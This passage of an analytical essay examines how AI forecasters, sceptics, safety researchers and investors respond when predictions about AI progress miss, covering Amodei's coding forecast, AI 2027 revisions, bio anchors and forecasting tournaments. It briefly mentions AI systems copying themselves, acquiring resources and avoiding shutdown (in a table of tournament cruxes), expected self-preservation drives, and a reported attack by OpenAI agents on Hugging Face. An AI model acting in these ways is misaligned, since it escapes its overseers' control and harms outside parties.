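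Amodei defended the forecast by applying it to his own company. In September he said Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. He later told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said "on many teams" but not uniformly.

*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an analysis by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, accepted this narrower reading and still found that the forecast had failed. It drew partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees. In October AI was writing about 50% of the code that Anthropic merged (added to software that other staff might use). Counting scripts that someone ran once and threw away would have brought the share closer to 90%, but few people who heard the forecast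 would have understood it to include them.

In early 2026 Amodei gave a fuller defence in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said the forecast had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic, and that people had wrongly taken him to mean that 90% of software engineers would be unnecessary. He called writing 90% of the lines "a very weak criterion", well short of doing 90% of an engineer's tasks. He had already made a similar point in the original talk, when he said programmers would keep part of the job. But this distinction doesn't address Redwood Research's criticism, which was also based on lines of code.

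Amodei also argued that good technology takes time to spread, because a large company has to get legal approval and set up the tools for its staff. Patel called this "cope", saying that an AI system should be easier to bring in than a new employee because it can read a company's files in minutes. Amodei answered that start-ups were adopting Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, months before large companies, although it was equally easy for both to install. This is a good explanation of why other companies trailed Anthropic, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic itself was at about 50%.

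Later figures are higher but hard to compare. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code, according to Fortune (2026). An undated Anthropic page, *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics*, puts the share written "with Claude Code assistance" at 70% to 90%, which could include code written mostly by people. Citing *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's mid-2026 report on AI's role in its own development, The Decoder said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code entering the production codebase. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) ("Claude now writes 90% of Anthropic's code") gave the figure for November.

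Those numbers probably measured different things, because together they suggest that Claude's share fell after January, which is hard to believe. The mid-2026 figure is the most useful because it comes with a description of the code it covers, and it is close to Redwood Research's count. On that measure, Anthropic seems to have reached Amodei's 90% between one and fourteen months late. By March 2026 even John Gruber, who had saved the forecast for a year expecting to laugh at it, wrote in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) that Amodei was wrong only in being "too facile".

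### The disappointment over GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Altman said that using it was like talking to an expert with a PhD in any subject. Many users had expected a leap as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but they found GPT-5 only modestly better and still prone to silly mistakes. They also objected when OpenAI removed an older model they liked, which the company soon restored for paying customers.

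Altman admitted that OpenAI had botched parts of the launch. He also blamed a fault in the software that chose which version of GPT-5 answered each question, which had made the model seem "way dumber" on the first day. This excuse was easy to check, because the answers should have improved once OpenAI fixed the fault. The fault could explain a bad first day, but not why some people were still unimpressed weeks later.

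Another explanation is that people thought GPT-5 had refuted the belief that much larger training runs produce much better models, when it hadn't tested that belief. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) think that GPT-5 was probably developed from the same base model as GPT-4o, which was released in 2024, though they add that outsiders are guessing about this. If they are right, the disappointment with GPT-5 is weak evidence about the effect of larger training runs, but it is evidence against the expectation that the next model number would bring a leap.

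Independent test results were less dramatic than either the marketing or the backlash suggested. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, estimated that GPT-5 could complete about half of software tasks that take a skilled person a little over two hours. This was roughly in line with the trend of earlier models, so anyone who had expected that trend to continue had little reason to revise their forecast.

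### AI 2027 and its revisions

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who had resigned from OpenAI, published the scenario *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland and others. In it, AI takes over all coding at a leading lab early in 2027, and superintelligence follows by the end of that year. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write it, subtitled the launch post "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated" (Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*).

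The date in *AI 2027* was complicated because it was the authors' mode, the single year they thought most likely. Their medians, the dates by which they thought the chance was 50%, were later. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview with Filan (2026), Lifland explains that they chose what seemed most likely for the main events, then filled in details they knew were improbable. He recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AI systems develop in the story.

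Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) recorded their median forecasts for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. The last row below applies the shift of about a year and a half that Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

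| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Newspapers reported in January that Kokotajlo had postponed his predicted catastrophe. Kokotajlo and his co-authors correctly objected that several newspapers had compared the old mode with a new median, which exaggerates the change. But Kokotajlo's median for AGI had still moved back by about two and a half years in nine months, so he estimated a longer wait for AGI than he had nine months earlier.

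The authors then moved their dates earlier. In April 2026 they said that AI coding had improved faster than they expected over the previous three to five months, citing new measurements of models including GPT-5.2, a successor to the model that had disappointed people the previous August. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update*, by a contributor to the original forecasts, describes how the authors drifted towards its more conservative dates during 2025 and then "snapped back".

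Lifland and Kokotajlo also graded the scenario. In February they concluded that progress on its measurable predictions had been about 65% as fast as predicted. They had expected AI to score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months late, though its revenue slightly exceeded their forecast. At 65% speed, the 21 months between publication and the start of 2027 become about 32, so events the scenario set in January 2027 would happen around the end of that year.

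Nearly half of the predictions concerned computing power, so the authors averaged by category and reported that figure, which was lower than the 75% they would have got by averaging the predictions individually. Their assessment was also harsher than at least one outsider's. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a post from the previous autumn, had put progress only about one month behind the story.

One of their grades depends heavily on which forecast counts as the original. The length of coding tasks that AI could handle had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical 2027 trajectory from their model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the graph they had published. The forecasters were right to correct an error in that graph, but readers in April 2025 saw the faster curve and are entitled to judge the forecast by it.

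By August 2026 the estimate had risen to 70–90% of the predicted speed, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Part of the rise may come from the choice of predictions, because the authors had dropped some old ones, including the mid-2025 test scores, which they had predicted badly. They also admitted clear misses. The story predicted that China would merge its AI projects into a national effort, which had not happened. It also predicted that public attention to AI would rise, but a survey showed no increase, and they called this their biggest error.

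### Why the bio anchors forecast was too late

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote a report that became known as "bio anchors". Cotra used comparisons with the human brain and with evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, and then estimated how soon companies would be able to afford it. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives the report's main result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

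By 2026 many people in the field thought Cotra's forecast of 2052 was far too late. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander attributes the error mainly to algorithms improving faster than she expected. She had predicted spending and chip prices fairly well, but she had assumed better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, and the real figure was around 200%. With some smaller errors in the same direction, this meant effective computing power (hardware multiplied by efficiency) grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. At those rates, a trillionfold increase takes about 12 years instead of 22.

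The efficiency figure came mainly from one study of an image-recognition task. That study implied gains of about 70% a year, but Cotra used a lower figure because she expected slower progress on a transformative system.

The explanation "We were right except for one number" has unusually good support here, although it resembles one of Tetlock's defences. Cotra wrote in 2020 that she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress, and a critic, Nostalgebraist, focused on that admission long before the forecast went wrong. Anyone can also test this explanation by putting the correct number into the model. When John Crox did this with a later version by Tom Davidson, the predicted date moved from 2043 to 2030.

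Alexander notes that 2030, the corrected model's date for AGI, "matches the current vibes". The date agrees with current opinion, but no event has confirmed it. If AGI arrives in 2045, the corrected model will have been wrong too.

Readers also disputed whether the number was the real cause. One suggested in the Astral Codex Ten comments that social pressure had determined Cotra's conclusion, and that if she had got algorithmic progress right, she would have adjusted something else to keep a respectable date. When she shortened her forecast in 2022, she attributed the change largely to thinking and conversation rather than to events. Alexander replied that only one suitable study existed in 2020, and that even rounding its figure up would have given a date much too late. The reader answered that Cotra's own revision had changed about five other things, so she had plenty of room to choose.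 Neither could prove his case, since motivated reasoning of this kind would leave almost no trace in the published report.

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had rejected the whole method in advance and expected AI sooner. Alexander credits him with the earlier date but says the new paradigm he expected never came. Some of Yudkowsky's defenders reply that models that reason at length before answering are that paradigm. They also think a forecaster deserves credit for the right answer, however impressive the less accurate report was.

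### Changed dates, definitions and methods

Critics often accuse AI forecasters of moving the goalposts. A forecaster can change the predicted date, the definition of the milestone, or the forecasting method.

A changed date is the easiest response to check, provided someone has kept the old statements and compares medians with medians. Forecasters often change a date because they have new evidence. Repeated changes in one direction, as with Tesla's promises of self-driving cars, are a warning sign, because a forecaster who expects to postpone the date again next year should postpone it now. The *AI 2027* forecast moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, as one would hope if the forecasters were following the evidence.

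We can check a changed definition by applying the old one to the new facts. Amodei made a prediction about "the code", and later defended a claim about Anthropic's code. He missed the original prediction by a wide margin and the narrower one by less. *AI 2027* first predicted a "superhuman coder". In a smaller change of this kind, its forecasters now predict an "automated coder", a system so useful that a lab would rather lose its human programmers than stop using it. They acknowledge that the first milestone is somewhat harder, so comparing the two dates understates how far the forecast slipped.

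The term "AGI" causes the most trouble, because labs can claim success, and sceptics can deny it, by changing the definition. OpenAI's charter defined AGI in 2018 as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In August 2025, Altman said that AGI was "not a super useful term", because people define it differently. That's a fair objection, but without the term it's harder to hold a company to what it promised. Commenters on Alexander's retrospective complained that people had made the standard for AGI stricter. One said that twenty years ago people would have called a program that could write both poetry and code AGI, but that they raised the standard once such programs existed.

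In August 2026 *AI 2027* also said that its forecasts now assume AI develops as fast as technically possible. If a government slows the labs down, a late milestone will no longer count against the forecasts. This is reasonable for forecasters who are campaigning for a slowdown, and they announced it before they needed it. But they should also say how large a slowdown would void the forecast, or almost any delay could serve as an excuse.

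Changed methods are the hardest for outsiders to judge. The same update added a way of predicting when the automated coder will arrive from "uplift", which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and guessed that full automation corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028. But if current uplift is only 1.04, which he treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, the growth takes 8.9 doublings and the automated coder would arrive in 2030.

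Kokotajlo was struck that the new method, the older one and a third based on revenue all gave him basically the same date. He chose the inputs for all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The authors concede that they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views. They tried to choose the inputs without looking at the results, although Lifland had already seen some results. They have put the model online, so critics can enter their own inputs. The best check would be to run the new method on the data available in April 2025.

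### When "right but early" is a fair defence

In 2026, it was often reasonable for forecasters to say they had been wrong only about the timing. Claude Code's annualized revenue had passed $2.5 billion by February, nine months after its release. Anthropic's own figures suggest that Claude was writing nearly all of the company's code within about a year of Amodei's deadline. Anyone who concluded from the failed forecast in September 2025 that AI coding was mostly hype was mistaken.

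They could have avoided this by looking at how much code AI was writing, not only at whether the share had reached 90%. The share at Anthropic, about 50%, was too low for the date Amodei had forecast, but it supported his general view because it was far higher than one would expect if AI coding had stalled.

Even the evidence against Amodei's judgment was modest. Redwood Research reads his words as giving about a 65% chance of success within six months, and so a 35% chance of failure. If a rival forecaster had put the chance of failure at 80%, and we had trusted the two equally, the miss should lower our confidence that Amodei was the better forecaster from 50% to about 30%. Epoch AI, a research group that compared forecasts of AI's progress in 2025 with the results, similarly argues that overshooting shouldn't change forecasters' views much. Forecasters expected higher test scores than AI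 achieved, but also underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about half.

The original miss still matters because people act on dates. A student who gave up programming in March 2025, or a company that stopped hiring programmers, needed to know what would happen by September. It didn't help them that the forecast was closer to the truth a year later. "AI will write 90% of the code eventually" is also a much weaker claim than the one Amodei made. Someone who repeated his forecast every month would eventually have been right without knowing anything about timing.

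The "right mistake" defense has a similar limit. *AI 2027* says that superintelligence might come soon and that the world should therefore prepare. That argument can justify acting on a 20% chance, but not calling the chance 50%.

Redwood Research was less troubled by Amodei's optimism than by his failure to say plainly that he had been wrong. It pointed out that he has an incentive to suggest that AI is progressing quickly, and that Anthropic's plans for reducing AI risks depend on people trusting what the company says. His statements don't show whether he exaggerated for commercial reasons or sincerely believed a convenient estimate.

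A larger test will come in early 2027, the date by which Anthropic has forecast "powerful AI". Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to make the forecast precise enough to check and gave it about a 6% chance of coming true. In his March 2025 talk, Amodei said with 70% or 80% confidence that AI as capable as Nobel Prize winners would arrive in two to four years. If it hasn't arrived by early 2027, the company's forecast will have failed, though Amodei will be able to point truthfully to his longer range.

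## How sceptics and safety researchers respond when AI surprises them

Amodei's prediction of when AI would take over coding was too early. Sceptics tend to make the opposite mistake and expect AI to progress more slowly than it does. For safety researchers, evidence that AI is behaving well can threaten a career spent warning about it. Sceptics and safety researchers often admit that AI has surprised them, but they seldom change their minds about where it is heading.

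### Forecasts that were too slow

Some of the world's best forecasters badly underestimated AI. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that includes Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events up to two years ahead. The rest were experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, and finally debated them in teams that mixed superforecasters and experts.

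The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how probable each group had thought the results that AI went on to achieve:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
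| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that the median superforecaster had expected the Olympiad gold in 2035 and the median expert in 2030.

The four results surprised both groups, but each was two to four times as probable on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. If the results were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But one general improvement in language models could have produced all four, so the true ratio is probably much closer to 4 to 1 than to 65 to 1.

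The experts may also have been more optimistic about technology. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Across the 38 questions that had been settled, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

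The superforecasters had some warning that they might expect too little progress from AI. Professional forecasters underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks when Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, asked them for predictions in 2021, and they did so again in his contest for 2023. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that AI experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did, so the experts' lead in the tournament may not be typical.

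None of this shows who is right about the danger. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of long-term risk. But that comparison covered every subject in the tournament, and accuracy about hydrogen prices may be a poor guide to a person's judgment of AI.

### When AI learned to forecast

Superforecasters have since been surprised by AI's progress at forecasting itself. The institute runs ForecastBench, which continually compares human and AI forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* recounts that the median member of the public once ranked second, behind the superforecasters, but had fallen to 22nd by October 2025 as AI models moved ahead. In July 2026 the institute reported that AI had matched the superforecasters.

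Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, has an obvious interest in denying that AI can match them. The company's *Not So Fast* argues that the institute's human scores go out of date, and that a new round would only "reset the clock" on the problem. In its work for clients, the company hasn't found that AI equals superforecasters, though it admits that the sample is small. It also points out that professional forecasters have beaten AI in every quarterly competition on the website Metaculus.

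The company's interest doesn't make its objection wrong. *AI forecasting in 2026* also puts AI behind the best human forecasters on Metaculus. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, raises the different problem that forecasters receive the current prediction-market price on some ForecastBench questions. By August, none of the 527 human and AI forecasters had reliably beaten that price, so a model can score well by staying close to it. This weakens the claim that AI has overtaken superforecasters, but it doesn't help Good Judgment much, because the superforecasters hadn't reliably beaten the price either. To judge whether the company is biased, we would want to know if it complained about out-of-date scores when its own forecasters were comfortably ahead.

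### Sceptical claims from 2025

Sceptics make four claims that are easy to confuse: that AI isn't useful, that progress has stalled, that the industry is a financial bubble, and that human-level AI is far away. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a post from late 2025, makes versions of all four. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and supports a lot of AI safety work. The author hopes that when the bubble bursts, EA members will re-examine their belief that AGI is close.

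The post says that businesses can't do much with generative AI that is useful or financially valuable. The success of Claude Code shows that this was wrong about software. The author had already conceded part of the point in the comments, saying that the technology has some practical and financial value in coding and customer support.

The post also mocks forecasters who keep postponing AGI. The median forecast on Metaculus slipped from 2030 to 2033 during 2025, and the post jokes in a footnote that at this rate it will have reached 2057 by 2033. But in spring 2026 the *AI 2027* forecasters moved their dates earlier, which suggests they were not postponing out of habit.

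Whether scaling has stalled is harder to settle, because people mean different things by it. The post cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who calculated that achieving a leap as large as the one between GPT generations through more reinforcement learning alone (training by trial and reward) would take a million times more computing power. It also cites Ilya Sutskever, who said the age of scaling was over and an age of research had begun. He now runs a small lab, which would benefit if ideas mattered more than computing power. Even if both are right, AI could keep improving through better methods.

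AI kept improving. In 2026 it solved famous open problems in mathematics, which is very hard to reconcile with the idea that progress had stalled. Sceptics had also emphasised ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that most people can do but on which the leading models scored under 5% in early 2025. By December 2025, OpenAI had reported a score above 50% for GPT-5.2. The post dismisses benchmarks as "contrived" and abstract. That is a reasonable view, but anyone who holds it can't consistently cite the low scores either.

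Other claims in the post remain open. Large revenues don't show that AI companies will make a lasting profit after paying for chips, electricity and research. The post also cites a survey in which 76% of AI experts thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would lead to AGI. Those experts may still be right, since a system can prove theorems without being able to do most people's jobs. One commenter replied that an expert who says "unlikely" could mean a chance above 10%, which would be enough to justify a lot of safety work.

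The author predicts that the bubble will burst but gives no date, writing that it might happen in six months or in three years and "Who knows". This is honest, but it means that no year without a crash can count against the prediction. In the comments, the author argues that a crash would be strong evidence against imminent AGI, while high share prices would be only weak evidence for it. The author compares this to chess, where a computer's inability to play would be strong evidence against imminent AGI, but its ability to play would be only weak evidence for it.

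Bayes' rule allows such an asymmetry only if the outcome that counts as strong evidence is unlikely. Suppose a sceptic gives near-term AGI a 5% chance and is 90% sure of a crash within three years. If a crash would lower the 5% to 4%, three years without one would have to raise it to 14%. Someone who is nearly certain of a crash should therefore change their estimate much more if it doesn't happen than if it does.

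The post lists the excuses that believers will make, such as claiming that safety measures held AI back, but it doesn't name any result that would prove the sceptics wrong. Other sceptics have been more willing to be proved wrong. Marcus has offered bets, and Gruber publicly admitted that Amodei had been mostly right about code.

### Did language models count against earlier pessimism?

The safety community's best-documented argument of this kind concerns whether AI can understand what people value. It involves the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded and which has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a machine that grants wishes literally. A man wishes for his mother to be out of a burning building, and the machine blows up the building and throws her body clear.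 Yudkowsky argued that people care about too many things for any short instruction to cover.

GPT-4 could easily identify what was wrong with that rescue. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that this ability should have made MIRI less pessimistic. He divided the problem into specifying what people value and making a powerful AI act on it. Barnett thought GPT-4 had largely solved the first part, since a programmer could ask it how good an outcome was and get about as sensible an answer as an ordinary person would give. He complained that MIRI's writers had treated specifying those values as a large part of the difficulty and hadn't acknowledged that it turned out to be easier than they expected, though he did not accuse them of predicting that AI would never understand human values.

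Yudkowsky and his colleague Rob Bensinger replied that Barnett had misread them. They said they had always expected a very intelligent AI to understand what people want, and that the difficulty was making it pursue those things. In their view, the complexity of human values mattered because the AI's goals had to capture all of it, and understanding human values would not by itself give the AI those goals.

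Their defence seems to predate GPT-4. Bensinger published an essay called *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* in 2013. *The Value Learning Problem*, a later paper by MIRI's Nate Soares, begins by warning that a machine that can understand its designers' intentions won't necessarily act on them. If MIRI's theory implies that a capable AI will understand human values whether or not it shares them, GPT-4's understanding of those values has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and shouldn't have changed MIRI's view of that part of the problem.

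Barnett still has a point about emphasis and timing. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom floods the workshop because he told it only to fill a cauldron. Listeners could easily have concluded that writing down the right instruction was a big part of the problem. MIRI also hadn't clearly predicted that a fairly good grasp of human values would appear in a system too weak to be dangerous, while researchers still had time to use it. On that narrower question, the evidence should have made pessimists slightly less pessimistic.

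Neither side had published probabilities for what a model like GPT-4 would do, so nobody can calculate how much either should have changed its views. Barnett chose his test after he knew the result. MIRI's supporters can't treat AI's overly literal mistakes as evidence of danger if they give no weight to its successes in understanding what people mean.

Yudkowsky was more willing to admit surprise about capabilities. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2023 that GPT-4 was smarter than he had expected that kind of technology to become. This was probably easier for him to admit, because faster progress made his warning more urgent.

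### Eight weeks of argument about extinction

In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The organisers paid bonuses for persuasive arguments, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* acknowledges that few people changed their minds. Critics suspected that participants hadn't engaged properly. One participant wondered whether strong team identities had encouraged "tribal stubbornness", and a reader noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

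Rosenberg and colleagues therefore organised a smaller and more intensive debate in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety work and paid for this project, recommended many of the eleven concerned participants. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued on a forum and held about 35 moderated video calls, in which they had to summarise each other's views.

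Both groups estimated the probability that, before 2100, AI would cause an "existential catastrophe", meaning extinction or a collapse of civilisation lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

The debate contributed little even to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after GPT-4's release. This counts in their favour, since people whose identity depended on predicting doom might have been expected to dismiss such good news.

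Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates of the risk. They and the organisers suggested about 250 possible cruxes, and participants made forecasts on the most promising. This table gives group medians for five events that might happen by 2030. The last two columns show how likely each group would consider a catastrophe by 2100 if the event happened.

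| Event by 2030 | Chance (concerned) | Chance (sceptics) | Risk if it happens (concerned) | Risk if it happens (sceptics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
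| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |

Whether AI would be found able to copy itself was one of the best cruxes for bringing the groups together, yet Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The sceptics would become ten times as worried if AI were found to have this ability, but they thought such a finding very unlikely. The concerned group would hardly be more worried, because they already expected such abilities.

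The mathematics question helps to explain why the results of 2026 haven't ended the argument. The sceptics gave AI a higher chance of solving new problems than the concerned group did, and neither group expected such a result to make them much more worried. A participant whose estimate of the danger stayed the same when AI began to settle famous conjectures was therefore responding as he had predicted.

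### What experts know about the arguments

Sceptics might not know the case for concern. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, and found two clusters of opinion. Experts in the first saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. Those in the second saw AI as an agent that people might be unable to control, and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

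Those in the first cluster knew less about AI safety research. Of all the experts surveyed, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea, basic to the field, that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. Even so, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

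Field suggests that explaining the concepts better would help, but the survey can't show that ignorance causes scepticism, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Most of the safety researchers in the sample, about ten people, came from one fellowship, and only 10% of the people Field contacted replied. The safety researchers were also somewhat less familiar than other experts with ordinary machine-learning concepts, so a sceptic could make the same complaint about them.

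The adversarial collaboration is better evidence on this point. Its eleven sceptics had read the main arguments and questioned specialists from organisations such as Google DeepMind, and they could summarise their opponents' case well. One of them listed progress "far faster" than recent forecasts among the best arguments for concern. They remained sceptics, so ignorance doesn't explain their views, though it may explain why some engineers are unworried.

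### Bias or different starting points?

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two perfectly rational people can't keep disagreeing if they started with the same prior beliefs and each knows what the other now thinks. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice. So a lasting disagreement could mean that somebody is biased, the two sides began with different priors, or each distrusts the other's reasoning.

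Different priors can explain much of the disagreement. Both groups in the collaboration thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would exceed people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. Their estimates of the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years were also close, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. But the median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

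A sceptic who initially puts the risk from AI at 0.1% can rationally stay calm through a lot of alarming news. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises that estimate only to about 1%, and three independent pieces of evidence that strong would raise it to about 50%. A sceptic at 0.1% also can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%. If all three pieces of evidence appeared and the estimate was still below 1%, the low starting point would no longer justify it.

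The opposing sides also seem to agree about the present. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Fridman's podcast. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk differed mainly over forecasts and over what causes what, and rarely over current facts or values. For example, Yann LeCun, a prominent optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a prominent pessimist, both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how quickly AI will become powerful and whether people could recover from a mistake. A new test score can't resolve much of their disagreement if they already agree about what today's systems can do. The method covers only public statements, though, and a guest with a hidden motive could offer the same arguments.

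It is also normal for experts to argue without converging. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations on other subjects. About 34% reported some change of belief, 24% reported none, and about 41% said it was complicated. By comparison, the two sides of the AI debate don't look unusually stubborn.

Some of the results do suggest that group membership matters. The question that would most change each group's estimate by 2030 was whether people like themselves had changed their minds. The typical sceptic would change their estimate if superforecasters became worried, but not at all if leading safety researchers became less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think that participants were mostly treating people they trusted as a source of information, assuming that such people would change their minds only for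 a good reason. That is sensible if the trust is deserved, but it means each group is waiting for its own side to change its mind first. An experiment like Kahan's could distinguish loyalty from trust by giving participants the same new argument and varying whether it appeared to come from a superforecaster or a safety researcher.

Personality may also matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* mentions that the sceptics met more of their deadlines and spent longer on each question, and that some early reviewers guessed the concerned group was more open to new experiences. With only 22 participants, this is tentative, but if it's right, temperament could affect which arguments people find convincing before any group loyalty develops.

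The precise numbers may also exaggerate the disagreement. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance, not chance, and gives the example of a die with hidden markings. If you know that one side has a star and three others might, the chance of rolling a star could be anything from one in six to four in six. One person might report the low figure and another the high one without disagreeing about the die. This can't explain the whole gap between 0.12% and 20%, but many participants stressed how speculative their numbers were.

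Tetlock's check, which compares people's reactions with what they said beforehand, already shows some mismatches in the collaboration. Concerned participants expected new AI policies to have little effect on their estimates of catastrophe risk, yet several lowered them within weeks because politicians were paying attention. When they spent ten minutes considering what they would conclude if AI killed people in two incidents of growing severity, their median estimate was 37%. When they spent about an hour on a similar question, it was 17%, lower than their starting estimate. Answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%, so two concerned participants could react to the same disaster in opposite ways.

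## Why investors keep or lose faith

An investor can back an AI company without believing its promises. She may think it will probably fail but would be worth a fortune if it succeeded, or she may plan to sell her shares to someone more optimistic. Investors sometimes put more money into a failing company because they have already invested in it, although the classic experiment on this effect has replicated poorly. They also kept funding OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but we can't infer from that what they concluded about its safety.

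### How investors differ from staff

An investor can own shares in dozens of companies, while a lab employee usually has one employer. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of 20 start-ups, and each has a 10% chance of turning that into $200 million. The fund can expect about two successes, which would double its money, even though each company will probably fail. If a missed milestone cuts one company's chance from 10% to 7%, its founders should be alarmed, but the fund's stake is still worth $14 million on average, so the fund manager can fully accept the bad news and do nothing.

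An investor can profit from beliefs she doesn't share. In 1936 the economist John Maynard Keynes compared professional investing to a newspaper contest in which readers win by guessing which faces other readers will find prettiest. Someone who thinks a company's forecast is absurd may still buy its shares if she expects other people to believe the forecast for another year.

Selection by exit also happens among investors. Those who lose faith in a public company can sell within seconds, which leaves the shares with more optimistic people. The economist Edward Miller argued in 1977 that when doubters can't easily bet against a share, its price reflects the views of the optimists. His argument applies even more to private companies such as OpenAI. A person who thinks OpenAI is worth half its valuation can refuse to invest, but that doesn't directly lower the price others agree to pay.

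Some investors are tied to a company much as its staff are. Large backers of a private company may be unable to sell quickly, and some small shareholders identify with a company as strongly as its employees do.

### Throwing good money after bad

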